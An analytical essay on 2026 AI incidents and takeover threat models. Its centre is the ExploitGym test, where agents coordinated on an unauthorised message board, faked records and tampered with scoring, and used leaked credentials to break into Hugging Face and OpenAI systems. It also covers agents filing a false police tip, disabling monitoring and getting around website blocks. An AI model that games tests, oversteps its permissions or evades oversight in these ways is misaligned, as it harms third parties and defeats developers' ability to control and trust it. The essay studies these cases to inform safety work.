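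A model that recognises tests may behave better or worse in them than in real work. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, relaying an OpenAI post of 3 December 2026, mentions a study of models that often reason about how developers are testing them. These models followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. Test results may therefore overstate or understate a model's safety, which makes evidence from real work especially valuable.

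### Stories that end up in the training data

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which includes *R.U.R.*, film plots, arguments about paperclips and news reports about Hubinger. They then train the model to act as an assistant and tell it that it is an AI. If most of the text about AI describes treachery, the model may have learned to predict treachery when an AI is about to lose power.

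Experiments have shown that training AI models on descriptions of a behavior can lead them to behave that way. Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained models on statements about invented chatbots, for example that one of them answers in German. When they later told a model that it was this chatbot, it could answer in German, although it had seen no example of the chatbot doing so. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained models on invented documents that described Claude as prone to cheating for rewards, and the models then cheated more. Further training removed the worst of the cheating.

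In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran what they call the first controlled study of how text about AI affects a model from the start of its training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and varied the amount of text about well-behaved or misbehaving AI in each one's training data. Adding invented documents about misaligned AI notably increased misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. The effects weakened but persisted after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

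The drop is large, but these models were far smaller than the leading ones, and a test score is different from conduct with real tools and real consequences. Tice and colleagues also created the documents for the study, so their results don't show how much difference one novel makes, or all novels together. The 36-point improvement came from adding favourable text. Developers can therefore add more of it, and the result gives writers little reason to stop publishing warnings.

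Even if stories influence machines in this way, a machine that copies a fictional rebel is different from the indifferent planner that researchers describe, and experiments could distinguish the two. If a model is imitating stories, it should misbehave most in settings that resemble fiction, whether or not misbehaving helps with its task. If it treats access and secrecy as useful means to its goal, it should seek them even in mundane settings, such as a package server for installing software.

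### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. Most of the known detail comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The METR report is by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

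OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. About 95% of those that later joined the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

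Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's designers estimate that the specified weakness is useless in 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these tasks found that it could leave messages on a shared server from which agents installed software, and it asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments. Agents set up mailboxes and gave each other chances to veto risky steps. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

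The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any task, and could have submitted it for full marks. But some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI's version didn't have. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, interfere with the scoring and falsify the records of their own actions.

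The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials left exposed on the internet. The next day agents used the credentials and previously unknown software flaws to start running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part, and they obtained some private data.

At first people thought the agents had gone to steal answers. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they were looking for solutions in Hugging Face's datasets, and quoted an employee there who said the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things". METR later concluded that the agents' main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked. Both accounts describe cheating on a test, and neither describes a wish for freedom or revenge.

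The agents' behavior still resembles what the argument from instrumental goals predicts. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access, information and credentials that might help the group. Several risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that could benefit only the other agents. The argument would not predict this of a machine with a purely selfish aim. METR suggests that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers, and a researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases.

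Many agents recognised that they were doing something wrong. One wrote that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and then added, "Yet goal solution." Another stopped because its task did not allow harm to real systems, but resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some refused, including one that wrote about the attack, "Clearly unethical. We won't." More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part in it.

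Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but thinks some outside process probably ended them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. One of these wrote that the service was probably overloaded and that it would wait for the service to recover. Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's network and eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster there. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start shutting down the test, and a day later the company connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

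METR's account has unusual limits, which its investigators acknowledge. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material. Copies of the same model had joined the attack. The investigators found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Summerfield's warning about human traits also applies here. When METR says that agents "believed" something, the safest reading is that they wrote it in their reasoning and acted on it. Expressions of excitement such as "OH MY GOD!" do not necessarily show that the agents felt excited.

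### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic searched its records and disclosed three incidents in July and a fourth in September. In all four, it was running security tests in which the models were supposed to attack invented targets but were mistakenly connected to the real internet. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. An unreleased model broke into unrelated accounts and then backed off. The models were carrying out the kind of attack they had been assigned, but against the wrong targets, so the incidents are better evidence of careless testing than of misaligned aims.

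Conduct that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October is harder to explain that way. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, reports that the company's agents sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, submitted a federal form after being told not to, and used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying.

OpenAI began publishing regular incident reports in September. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) highlighted an agent that had removed an "obligation to be subservient". The phrase could have come from the robot Radius in *R.U.R.*, and incidents that fit the takeover story are likely to get more attention than a form filed by mistake. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected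 this behaviour was a side effect of training the model to resist malicious instructions, but wasn't sure.

An incident in October may have involved Google's models. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a weak, second-hand source, describes an experiment in which the company Trajectory Labs gave about 40 agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up. The task was to obtain the official answers to mathematical problems that didn't exist. The agents probed the live website of the research group Epoch AI for administrators' passwords. When the experimenters moved them to a copy of the site, some noticed and found their way back to the real one. After someone blocked the direct route, they tried others. Trajectory Labs said that the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

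Totals are harder to interpret than single cases. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the month to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. The news about Hugging Face came in the later period and probably led people to report more. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 attempts by models to manipulate people, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can't tell which model is more inclined to manipulate without knowing the number of runs for each.

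People can also mistake ordinary computer failures for an AI takeover. In November, failures disrupted Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the American aviation regulator. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible, while saying he was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack. Investigators attributed the failures to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

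### Which steps have happened

The public record up to early December 2026 covers the early part of a takeover story much better than the later part.

| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acting against instructions | Observed | The Hugging Face attack, the federal form |
| Coordinating without permission | Observed | About 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board |
| Deceiving or disabling oversight | Partly observed | Small-scale faking of records, interference with monitoring |
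| Resisting shutdown | Partly observed | Some models in experiments |
| Gaining outside resources | Partly observed | Credentials and computing access, lost within days |
| Keeping one aim across tasks and systems | Not observed | Agents shared notes, but to pass the same test |
| Holding resources that people can't take back | Not observed | None |
| Defeating a determined human response | Not observed | None |
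| Lasting control over humanity's future | Not observed | None |

The deception observed in AI systems only partly matches the *AI 2027* story, in which Agent-4 hides its aims from the people in charge. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained faked records, all in small trials, and wherever METR could see a reason, the agent was trying to fool the automated scorer. A later case is closer to the story. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to California's attorney general, OpenAI found in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A system that disables a monitor may be removing an obstacle to its task or hiding a plan, and the act alone doesn't show which.

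Persistence alone doesn't show a lasting aim. OpenAI erased an earlier message board when it rebuilt its server in early July, and within days new agents had created another. The agent that started the main new board didn't know about any earlier one. Similar models with similar tasks had found the same trick again, so the new board doesn't show that one organisation had survived an attack. The board's founder did pass its notes to an agent with the same task and more time, but the notes were about passing ExploitGym. A system would show a lasting aim if it kept pursuing something after its task had ended, or prepared a later model to pursue it.

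The takeover story also requires more control over resources and more resistance to shutdown than these incidents showed. The agents used computing power that other people paid for and could withdraw. When Hugging Face withdrew it, the agents in METR's examples waited or reported the loss to their peers. In the Epoch AI case, agents went further and looked for a way around a block. But they were following an order never to stop, and they faced a website's defenders, not a government or company determined to shut them down.

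Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that their owners can't easily clean up. Such a botnet would change the table because it would be a resource outside human control. If none has appeared by September 2027, that will be only weak evidence against his claim, because he described what a swarm could be capable of without predicting that one would do it.

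### Early steps or failed safeguards

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about AI, said in November, "We are already seeing significant loss of control events happening." One of the METR investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. OpenAI also used the term "warning shot".

Others see ordinary negligence. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he complained of "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth before safety. He counted it as one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that these were losses of control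 that OpenAI had reported, not confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the case. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem.

Bonta has plenty of evidence. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring to the test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though it has since improved its methods with the benefit of hindsight. It also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

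A hundredfold reduction is less comforting at this scale. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of agents would attack infrastructure without these protections and 0.1% would with them. Among 20,000 agents, 20 would still attack, and even a few agents can have a large effect, since a single request for help started the main message board.

Bonta and Russell can both be right. A takeover would itself be a failure of engineering and containment, and serious accounts of one usually include careless developers. The two men differ over whether better management would be enough, which depends on why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced them. Unauthorised communication also increased, probably because the company had taught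 agents to work together elsewhere. The attack will look like an early industrial accident if developers can find and remove such causes, but Russell's interpretation will be more convincing if the conduct keeps returning in new forms as models improve.

Assessors could meet Khlaaf's demand for testable claims by specifying in advance which results would help decide between these explanations. If the engineering explanation is right, serious cases should become rare once developers repair impossible tasks, reward agents for stopping and switch the monitors on. Cases that persisted in ordinary work, with solvable tasks and working safeguards, would count against that explanation. So would cases of agents hiding their actions from people when no score was at stake, or keeping access they no longer needed. Comparing weaker and stronger models under the same safeguards would show whether the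 problem grows with ability.

METR's investigation did not cover some of the most useful questions, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and how training led to their behavior. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to answer both questions after such incidents.

In November OpenAI gave four outside groups access to internal material. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at the company for four months. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims they will test: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. He complains that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's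 chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.
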